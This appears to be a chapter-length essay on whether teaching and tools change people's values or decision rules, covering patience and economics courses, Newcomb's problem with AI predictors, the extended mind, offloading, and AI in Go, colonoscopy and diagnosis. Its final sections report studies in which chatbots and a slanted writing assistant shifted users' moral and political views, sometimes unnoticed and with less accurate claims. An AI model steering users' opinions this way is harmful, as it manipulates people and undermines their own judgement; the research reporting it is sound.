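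Consistency is closer to D because it concerns choices rather than beliefs. A rise in it could mean that the girls in Malawi got better at pursuing what they already wanted. J-PAL reports that changes in preferences, cognitive ability and personality account for only about a third of the effect. The rise could also mean that some of the girls adopted a simple rule where they had none before, and the index can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Someone who always puts the same amount of money in both accounts, to make the worse outcome as good as possible, is perfectly consistent. She is following the worst-case rule that Ruth used when she took the train every morning. That rule would earn a perfect score in the laboratory, and so would the expected-utility rule that replaced it. If schooling had moved every girl in the trial from the worst-case rule to the expected-utility rule,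 their consistency might not have changed.

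## How teaching changes what people prefer and which rule they follow

The consistency index can't show whether the girls in Malawi learned to pursue their old aims more steadily or acquired new ones. To find out whether teaching changes what people want, researchers have to measure a particular value and compare people who took a course with people who didn't. Economists have mostly done this with patience (the weight a person gives to later rewards relative to earlier ones) and self-interest, both of which belong to taw's D.

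### Putting a number on patience

Sutter, Weyland and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Literacy, Experimental Preference Measures and Field Behavior*, used a standard method with German teenagers. Each student made 20 choices between €10.10 today and another sum in a week, which rose from €10.10 to €13.90 in steps of €0.20. Suppose a student takes the money today until the later sum reaches €11.10, and waits once it reaches €11.30. The researchers put her point of indifference halfway between, at €11.20, so her premium for waiting is €1.10. If every extra euro is worth the same to her, then:

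weekly discount factor = 10.10 ÷ 11.20 = 0.90

weekly discount rate = (11.20 ÷ 10.10) − 1 = 0.109, or about 11 per cent

The discount factor is what a euro next week is worth to her today. The more patient she is, the closer the discount factor is to 1 and the discount rate is to zero.

A second list makes both dates a week later, so the student chooses between being paid in one week or in two. A student who wants €1.10 to wait a week starting today, but only €0.50 to wait a week starting next week, is present-biased. She will plan to wait, then change her mind when the day arrives.

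These rates are very high. At 11 per cent a week, a euro would have to grow to more than €200 in a year to be worth waiting for, and hardly anyone applies that rate to all their money. Some students may demand a high premium because they need cash, doubt that the experimenters will come back, or don't think of the extra sum as interest. A fall in the premium after a course could therefore mean that students care more about the future, or that one of these other factors has changed.

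### Lessons in waiting

Alan and Ertac (2017), in *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, tried to teach patience to children of about nine and ten in Istanbul. Teachers at 37 state schools volunteered, and Alan and Ertac randomly assigned 25 of the schools to teach the course in one of two terms and the other 12 not to teach it. The course took at least two hours a week for eight weeks. In one story, a girl called Zeynep wants a bicycle but is often tempted by cheaper things, and a time machine shows her one future in which she saved up and another in which she didn't. Alan and Ertac didn't want teachers simply to tell children to wait, so in another story, about twin sisters who differ in patience, the class discusses the possibility that one of them spends early and never regrets it.

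To measure patience, the researchers gave each child five tokens to exchange for toys and other small gifts. The child divided them between a bowl for today and a bowl for next week, where each token earned an extra quarter of a token. In an anonymous round of this task, six months to a year after the course, untaught children put an average of 2.23 tokens in today's bowl, and taught children put in about 0.7 fewer. Taught children were also about 10 percentage points less likely to get a low grade for behaviour, although the teachers who graded them had also taught the course.

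Alan and Ertac later traced about 63 per cent of the children to their middle schools, 27 to 34 months after the course, when they had new teachers and classmates. When choosing between today and two weeks later, untaught children took 2.06 tokens today and taught children took 0.26 fewer, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. When the choice was between two and four weeks later, the difference was 0.23 standard deviations. The effect lasted only among children who had done well at school before the course. Even so, it was unusually durable for a course of about sixteen hours of stories and games.

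The children's values may not have changed, and Alan and Ertac say they can't claim that they did. A child who pictures the bicycle for the first time may agree that she had been leaving something out. By the test proposed for Ruth, the child has become better at applying the values she already had. Another child may have come to admire patient people and want to be one, which is a new value. Both children would move the same tokens to the later bowl, so their choices don't show whether their values changed.

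Sutter and colleagues studied a more technical course, with a sample of 645 students aged about 16, in eleven schools, who had eight hours of lessons over four weeks. Some classes learned about payslips, investment, inflation and common mistakes with money. Others studied monetary policy or carried on with their usual lessons. Before the course, students wanted an average premium of €1.20 to wait a week for their €10.10. In the financial classes, the premium fell to €0.98 after the course and €0.86 about half a year later. In the other classes, it stayed roughly level or rose slightly.

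Sutter and colleagues repeated the questions three to almost five years after the course, when the students were about 20. They could match only 228 students, about a third, to their original answers. Those who had taken the financial course still wanted less in return for waiting when the choice was between one week and two weeks from then. When the choice was between that day and a week later, the difference was no longer statistically significant, even with one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. This is some evidence that the effect lasted about four years, the typical gap between the course and this last round, but it comes from a minority of the students and only one of the two lists.

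The students whose financial knowledge improved most also tended to become the most patient, perhaps because they had learned to compare returns. Someone who has learned about interest may notice that earning €1.20 on €10.10 in a week is a 12 per cent return, which no savings account pays. If she has €10 to spend in the meantime, or can borrow it, she should wait for the larger sum however impatient she is. She would then make more money without caring more about her future than before.

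### Is it easier to change the young?

For *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023) randomly chose half of 108 villages in western Uganda and offered the self-employed people there one day of training in budgeting, saving, borrowing and investment that strongly emphasized the benefits of delaying consumption. About 15 months later, they offered people choices such as 5,400 shillings today or 6,000 in a month. The analysis covers 1,217 people aged 16 to 82.

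Overall, the training made no difference to patience. But among people aged 24 or under, those in the villages with training assigned 14.6 percentage points less of their money to the earlier date than those in the other villages, who assigned 77 per cent. They were also more likely to report saving. People over 24 didn't change. The young people's understanding of interest and inflation hadn't improved, so the explanation that fits the German students doesn't apply to them. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the training most likely changed how much the young people valued the future.

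The younger group had only 209 people, though, and the effect is suspiciously large. One day of training produced an effect of about half a standard deviation, about twice as large as the Turkish course produced in eight weeks. Kaiser and colleagues describe another trial that gave fifteen hours of financial education to members of Ugandan youth clubs, who were 24 on average. It had no effect on patience after one year or after five.

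Kaiser and colleagues also combined their own trial with ten others. The average course reduced impatience by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the true average could well be zero. Courses for primary-school children reduced it by about 0.18, but the estimated effect shrank with age and was indistinguishable from zero for people in their twenties. Effects also seemed to fade after about 20 months. One of the ten was an earlier version of the German study, which Kaiser and colleagues summarise as having no effect on patience. The later version's more favourable result therefore deserves some caution.

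The results may mean that values become harder to change after early adulthood, which would fit other research finding that personality changes most in youth. The results also have other possible explanations. The trials with children differ from those with adults in country, length and content. The Ugandan trial avoids this problem, but its young people started out less patient than their elders. Without training, they assigned 77 per cent of the money to the earlier date, compared with 67 per cent for the over-24s, so they had more room to become patient. Older people also tend to have dependants, debts and a business to run, which a day's training doesn't change. They might have come to value the future more and still had good reason to take the money now.

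### Whether economics makes people selfish

The courses in patience were designed to change people. Economics courses might also change them, though unintentionally, because their textbook models usually assume that everyone looks after only their own interests.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had American students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Two players each chose privately whether to cooperate or defect. They got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Defecting therefore paid a dollar more whatever the other player did. Economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time, and other students 38.8 per cent. Some of the gap arose because more of the economics majors were men, who defected more often, but about 17 percentage points remained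 after Frank and colleagues controlled for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

The gap between economics majors and other students nearly vanished when players could promise beforehand to cooperate. The economics majors then defected 28.6 per cent of the time and the others 25.9 per cent. Nobody could enforce the promises or find out who had broken one, so a purely selfish player would still have defected. Most of the economics majors evidently cared about something besides their own payoff. The economics majors may have read the situation differently from the others. When explaining their choices, 31 per cent of them mentioned only features of the game, compared with 17 per cent of the other students.

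A gap like this can come from selection, if people who were already more self-interested, or more inclined to treat a game as a puzzle about payoffs, chose to study economics, or from training, if the course made them so. Frank and colleagues thought they had preliminary evidence for training from comparing how introductory economics and astronomy students answered questions about honesty. The apparent effect of economics was stronger under a lecturer who favoured game theory than under one interested in Maoism and economic development. But students had chosen their own courses, and those who pick economics might also be the ones most easily swayed by it.

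Random assignment solves that problem. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) had 276 students at a Californian university play several games, read a short lesson on a screen, and play the games again. One version of the lesson taught that economists assume people are self-interested and maximise their payments, and showed how to work out the best move on that assumption. A control version described how economists design games.

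In one of the games, the ultimatum game, a proposer offers another player part of $20. If that player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers who read about self-interest cut their average offer by 46 per cent, from $8.76 to $4.70. Those who read the control lesson cut theirs by 7 per cent.

This is a dramatic change for a few minutes' reading, but the students' values may not have changed. They also read that the other player does best to accept any offer. A proposer who believes that has reason to offer less, even if she is no more selfish than before. The dictator game is a better check because one player divides the money and the other has no say. The lesson made people more self-interested in that game too, though it hadn't discussed it. But the lesson's heading presented it as an explanation of how to play such games, and the students played again within the hour, so they may have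 been following instructions without adopting the rule outside the experiment.

The question of what students take home is closer to the one that Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, investigated. They surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, some taking one of four courses in intermediate microeconomics and the rest taking a course in nutrition. The students played games for real money at the start and the end of the term. The researchers then calculated a difference in differences:

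effect of economics = (economics at end − economics at start) − (nutrition at end − nutrition at start)

For example, suppose the economics students give away $4.00 at the start and $3.80 at the end, while the nutrition students give away $4.50 and then $4.30. The economics students are less generous from the start, which is selection. Both groups drop by 20 cents, so the estimated effect of the economics course is zero. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the course.

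Girardi and colleagues found that an intermediate economics course had no discernible effect on students' self-interest, or on how selfish they expected other people to be. Girardi (2024) writes in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that the economics students began the term slightly less generous and much more favourable to markets than the nutrition students, and then changed about as much as they did. With 207 people, the study could have missed a small effect. Students in an intermediate course have also usually taken an introductory one, so they may already have changed when they first learned the selfish model.

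Even so, selection explains more of the gap than one might infer from the brief lesson. The two newer studies are compatible because Ifcher and Zarghamee measured behavior just after people read an argument, while Girardi and colleagues measured what remained at the end of a term. An older study, *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (Yezer and colleagues, 1996), points the other way. The researchers left envelopes of money in classrooms, and people in economics classes were more likely to post them to the addressee.

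### An ethics class and what students eat

Ethics teachers hope to affect what students value, or at least whether they act on it. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

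Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards the figure stayed at 52 per cent for the students who had discussed charity but fell to 45 per cent for those who had discussed meat. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. A later study by the same philosophers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, again found that meat purchases fell.

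The receipts make this better evidence than most, because it doesn't rely on students' accounts of their own behavior, and they had no reason to think about an experiment while buying lunch. How their thinking changed is less clear. Some may have learned new facts about farming and judged them by the values they already had. Others may already have disapproved of cruelty and only now connected it with lunch. Only those who came to care about animals in a new way would have changed their values, and we can't tell from the receipts which students did.

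### How philosophers answer Newcomb's problem

None of these courses tried to replace the rule people use to choose. Philosophers who study decision theory, however, spend years on such rules, and the main ones lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers what they would do in that problem.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Other answers |
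|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers who responded | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Specialists in decision theory | 21% | 73% | 6% |

The specialists were more likely to have chosen an answer. Among people who chose one, 78 per cent of specialists took both boxes, compared with 56 per cent of all philosophers.

These percentages could reflect either training in decision theory or selection into the field, as with the economics majors. People may start with mixed intuitions, study the arguments and come to accept that the contents of the box are already fixed. Or those who find that argument compelling from the start may be more likely to enjoy decision theory and make a career of it, while those who would take one box may find the field wrong-headed and go elsewhere. Departments may also prefer to hire people who share the majority's view. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, so someone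 would have to ask students before and after a course, with a comparison group, as Girardi and colleagues did, or follow philosophers and see which of them switch.

The answers also reveal only the philosophers' criterion, and their everyday procedure may be quite different.

### When an AI is the predictor

Most people have never heard of Newcomb's problem, so their choices show which rule they follow without training. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave a version of it to 1,305 people online. Box A held a sure $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was. For comparison, Naito and Shirado told some participants that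 a random device had filled Box B.

In a separate experiment, people read three everyday stories with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will go to interviews elsewhere. You now have to decide whether to accept another interview.

| Experiment | People | Took only Box B, or its equivalent, with AI prediction | Same choice in comparison groups |
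|---|---|---|---|
| First box experiment | 200 | 41.0% | 26.0% with a random wheel |
| Second box experiment | 601 | 45.0%, or 42.0% after chatting with the AI | 15.3% with a random generator |
| Everyday stories | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction |

In the second experiment, the chatbot asked some participants about their purchases and their attitude to risk, then told them it knew what they would do. This conversation made no difference. The label "AI" was enough, and in the stories a human expert worked at least as well.

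Naito and Shirado argue that the prediction moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning, that is, towards treating their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. That would be a remarkable change of rule, brought about by one sentence of instructions. But the payoffs make it doubtful. If *p* is the probability that the AI has correctly predicted the person's choice, evidential decision theory gives:

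EU(only Box B) = 3*p*

EU(both boxes) = 1 + 3(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

The two choices have equal expected utility when the AI's accuracy, *p*, is 2/3, so evidential decision theory favours taking only Box B when *p* is higher. In the original problem, where the prize is far larger, an accuracy barely above 1/2 is enough. Participants in the second experiment estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. At 62 per cent, taking only Box B has an expected utility of $1.86 and taking both has one of $2.14, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes.

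Some people put the accuracy above two-thirds, and for them evidential reasoning favored taking one box. If this reasoning explained why people chose differently, those who took one box should have given higher estimates than those who took both, but their estimates weren't clearly higher. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also vary in how closely they link what they expect to do with what they do. They couldn't measure that link for each person, because each person chose only once, so they estimated it from the choices it was supposed to explain.

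Many participants may have been confused. Even when a random device filled the box, between 15 and 26 per cent gave up the guaranteed dollar, which neither theory recommends. Some participants facing the AI wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what it would predict. One assumed the AI would see them as cautious, so they took only Box B. But if the AI had predicted the cautious choice of taking both boxes, Box B was empty and the participant got nothing.

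The experiments have other limits. The AI made no real predictions. In the first experiment, for example, the researchers set it to always predict that people would take only Box B, so doing so left them a dollar worse off. The stakes were small, and the stories involved no money. One reader of the job story declined the second interview to avoid jeopardising the offer, which suggests that they hadn't accepted that the decision was final.

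In a final experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each one. When the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, the share who did so stayed about the same. When it always predicted that they would take both, the share fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round. Naito and Shirado stress that this is still twice the 15.3 per cent who gave up the dollar with a random generator, though those people had played only once. The fall could have happened without anyone changing the rule they follow, because Box B was empty every time in that group, and seeing that repeatedly is a good reason to take the dollar under either theory.

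## How computers become part of a decision

Naito and Shirado's participants chose differently when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, but they still made the choice themselves. People more often give a machine part of the work of deciding. The machine can filter or mark what they see, calculate an estimate or a recommendation, or carry out or block the action. Medicine has working examples of all three.

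During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, some of which (adenomas) can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 40.4 per cent of patients without the software and 54.8 per cent with it.

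Hospitals use other software to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leave the staff to act on the number. One such model did poorly when researchers tested it independently. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

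Software can screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor's decision. In a trial with 900 people, an autonomous system caught 87.2 per cent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those who didn't, with no specialist checking its readings on the spot. Automatic emergency braking goes further and overrides a driver who hasn't reacted to an obstacle.

In Ruth's morning, the box on the screen changes her input, the sepsis score replaces her estimate, and the eye test and the brakes take over her choice rule and its execution. A tool's role also depends on how people use it. A doctor who removes whatever the software marks is treating a filter as a recommendation, and one who never questions a recommendation has in effect handed over the action.

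### Otto's notebook

When Ruth followed her phone's instructions, her new decision procedure included both her and the phone. In *The Extended Mind*, a much-debated 1998 paper, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers go further and argue that a tool can literally become part of its user's mind.

"The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine rotating a shape, or press a button that rotates it on the screen and see whether it fits. Suppose a future player had a brain implant that rotated the shapes as the button does. Most people would call that part of the player's thinking. The button performs the same computation, so the only reason to treat it differently is that it is outside the head, and whether that matters is the point in dispute. The resulting rule, which philosophers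 call the parity principle, is that a process counts as part of thinking wherever it happens if it would count as part of thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down everything he learns. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked up the address.

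One objection is that someone could take Otto's notebook away. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with the idea that the real mind is only what a person can bring to any task, but they think the objection shows only that the connection has to be reliable. Inga can also lose access to her memory, through sleep, drink or injury. They consider Otto's case a clear one because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it's relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are unsure whether a belief requires that.

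In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of sliding from the claim that a thing interacts closely with a mind to the claim that it is part of one. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle without being part of it. They say that to know whether something belongs to a mind, we have to look at what goes on inside that thing, which requires a "mark of the cognitive".

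Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve representations that have meaning in their own right. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agreed on what they stand for, while his brain states need no such agreement. They also argue that brains process information on different principles from notebooks or DVD players, and that tools differ so much from one another that no single science is likely to cover them all.

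Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides were largely talking past each other. On his account, the pencil doesn't have to think to be part of a thinking system. A single neuron doesn't think either, but being connected in the right way makes it part of a system that does. He has also argued that some ordinary thinking relies on conventional symbols, as when a person pictures overlapping circles to work out a problem about sets. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes what circles on paper mean, but that how a mental picture of them gets its meaning is a separate question.

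Clark answers the joke by explaining how a part may lack a property that the whole has, but he still needs to meet the demand behind it and explain which wholes are minds. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled account of this either, so their proposal can't decide the matter alone.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, Ruth's decision procedure changed once she came to rely on her phone, and a flat battery is a sort of temporary injury. Adams and Aizawa would say that she has the same procedure as before and some new equipment. The two sides agree about how she will choose with and without the phone, but disagree about whether to attribute the change to Ruth or to her equipment. This matters for responsibility. Clark and Chalmers suggest, for example, that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

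Under their conditions, an AI's advice counts most clearly as part of the user's mind when the user accepts it automatically. Awkwardly, this is also when the user is least likely to catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who checks every answer is using the AI more like a book or a colleague.

### When people offload

Psychologists can study cognitive offloading without settling where the mind ends. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do part of a mental task, such as writing down a long multiplication or shuffling Scrabble tiles to find a word. Unlike Otto, who has little choice, most people can choose whether to offload a task.

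People sometimes use a computer for part of a decision because it is faster. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that Tetris players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their heads but about 300 to rotate it on screen (200 to select the button and 100 for the shape to turn). Players therefore press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to get it into position.

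People also offload because they distrust themselves. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, gave people a memory task in which each item they remembered unaided earned 10 points. They could set reminders instead, but then each item earned less. The best choice depends on how good the person's memory is:

break-even value with reminders = 10 × (accuracy unaided ÷ accuracy with reminders)

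If each item remembered unaided earns 10 points, someone who remembers 60 per cent of items unaided and all of them with reminders breaks even when reminded items earn 6 points each, and should rely on memory if they earn only 5. People responded to the point values, but they used reminders too often to earn the most points, partly because they underestimated their own memories.

In the experiment, participants lost a few points when they used a reminder they didn't need. Someone still learning a skill also loses practice by handing the work to a tool.

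### Students who lose the tutor

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students practised mathematics with their usual books and notes, with a GPT-4 chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a version of it that used teachers' advice to give hints and withhold full solutions. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without help.

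During practice, students with the ordinary chat program scored 48 per cent better than those with only books and notes, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent better. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary program scored 17 per cent worse than the group without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as that group.

The exam came straight after practice, so it measured what students had learned that day, not whether they had lost existing skills. The results do show that the tool's design matters, because both groups used the same underlying model, but one program let students skip the steps they were supposed to be learning.

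### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of Go, a complex board game, were already skilled when computers overtook them. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became publicly available the next year. Players could study with these programs but had to compete without them, so records of competitive games show how well the players could do unaided.

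Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that such a comparison works only if the program is better than the players, because a program at their level couldn't reliably judge their moves.

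The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. *Computers and chess masters* describes a related analysis that estimated the gain at over half a percentage point within a year of the first free program's release and about two percentage points within two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Memorising the program's moves can't account for all of the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues set aside the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's choice, they found that the rest had also improved. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's line got better too. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence never seen before by move 21.

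Their explanation, that AI helped by encouraging players to try new moves, has weaker support. For each game, they identified the first move that made the sequence historically new, and compared such moves with all the others on their index of quality:

improvement in other moves = 0.60

improvement in new moves = 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11

New moves improved more than other moves, but they had started out 0.61 points worse and were still about 0.1 points worse afterward. Each game also has only one new move by definition, so most of the improvement must have come from players judging ordinary positions better. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), a study of 118,348 games going back to 1600, also found that AI disrupted how players open the game only modestly and briefly.

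A rise in Go players' skill after 2016 could have other causes, such as better online training. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides the best evidence against this. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The cognitive scientist Robert Goldstone argues in *Building Inner Tools* that people make tools inside their heads as well as outside them, as when part of the brain becomes specialised for reading. The Go players used an external tool to build an inner one. They still want to win, but they have become better at estimating who is winning.

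### Doctors on the days without AI

Doctors who use detection software in colonoscopy don't study with it in the same way, and might come to depend on the boxes it draws. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on some days and off on others, at random. The study compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

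Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

The result drew wide attention as evidence that AI erodes skill, but it could have other explanations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the rate before the software was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something about the patients or the clinics had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations.

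Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

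| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Once it was gone, neither they nor the more experienced doctors differed significantly from where they had started. The less experienced doctors' detection rate did appear to rise from 31.9 per cent at the start to 36.3 per cent after the software was removed, but the difference almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, which raised the group's overall rate. With so few examinations from some doctors, the study could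 also have missed a small lasting gain or loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Doctors who expect a box to appear may search the screen less thoroughly, and may go back to searching properly once the boxes have gone for good. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a habit rather than lost a skill. That would be less worrying, though patients examined on days without AI would still be worse off. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, in which detection without the software didn't decline, although doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a decline caused by the software.

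The Go players gained from AI, the students using ordinary chat learned less, and the doctors probably changed little in the long run. These results may differ because of who does the work when the tool is available. Go players have to find their own moves in every competitive game and can then compare them with the program's, whereas a student who copies a solution has no work of their own to compare.

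### Whether the pair beats its members

Most people will keep their tools, so it also matters how well they decide with them. A person with AI may do better than the person alone without doing better than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, found that pairs beat people working alone by g = 0.64 but fell short of the better member working alone by g = 0.23. The losses came in tasks that required a decision. Pairs tended to beat the better member when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

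This pattern is easy to explain. Suppose a program is right in 92 cases out of 100 and a doctor overrules it in 20. If 4 of those were mistakes that the doctor corrects, and the other 16 were right answers that the doctor spoils, then the pair's score is:

92 + 4 − 16 = 80

If the doctor would have scored 74 alone, they have improved with the program's help, but they would have scored higher still by agreeing with it every time. A person can improve on a strong program only by knowing when it is wrong, which is harder than knowing a fair amount about the subject.

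In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76 per cent and the others scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, having access to it made almost no difference to the doctors' conclusions.

The larger and more recent studies of real patients are more encouraging, at least when people using AI are compared with people alone. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, 105,934 women had their scans read either by the standard two readers or with AI support. The AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44 per cent. In the completed trial, cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI than without. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and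 colleagues studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where a tool based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

In both settings, the tool was a fixed part of the routine, whereas the doctors in the GPT-4 trial had to decide when to ask and whether to believe the answer. But neither study tested AI alone on the same patients, so neither shows that people working with AI do better than AI alone.

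GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations behind current models, and Sánchez, searching until August 2026, found only the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, so the evidence is out of date. If the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data holds, stronger models will improve the decisions a person and an AI make together but leave fewer cases in which the person adds anything. There is also no reason to be confident that people will spot the AI's errors. Sánchez cites experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

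### Advice that changes the adviser's client

People can't check advice on what to value against a later outcome, as they can check advice on a diagnosis against the patient's later condition. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT, which had sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Their judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it.

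A computer can influence people's views without being asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers in a later survey also favoured it. Many didn't notice that the assistant was slanted.

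Both experiments used early models and measured opinions within minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models shifted political opinions, and developers could make them considerably more persuasive through further training and instructions. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

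By the test proposed for Ruth, a shift in opinion may be either a correction or a new value. A reader of ChatGPT's argument may have corrected a mistake by recognising a consideration they already cared about. But people were randomly assigned an argument to read, and the two groups' opinions moved apart. If both groups had been correcting mistakes, their opinions should have moved closer together. At least some people therefore adopted a view because it was the one they were shown. The 80 per cent who denied any influence would have had no reason to reconsider that view.

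### Who can change a borrowed procedure

A person who uses somebody else's software also depends on what its supplier does later. Suppose Ruth's phone uses her original figures, in which the train is worth 4 and driving has an expected utility of 1, and tells her to take the train. Overnight, the supplier sends out an update that gives more weight to crowding, which lowers the train's value to 0, so in the morning the phone tells her to drive. Ruth, the sky and the traffic bulletin are the same as the day before, but the supplier has changed the rule she follows without her involvement.

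Clark and Chalmers considered a similar case, in which someone else slips an entry into Otto's notebook, and gave no firm answer on whether Otto would believe it. He would act on it as readily as on any other entry, but he never accepted it. Ruth may have considered the app's advice carefully when she began to use it, but that consideration doesn't extend to a version released a year later.

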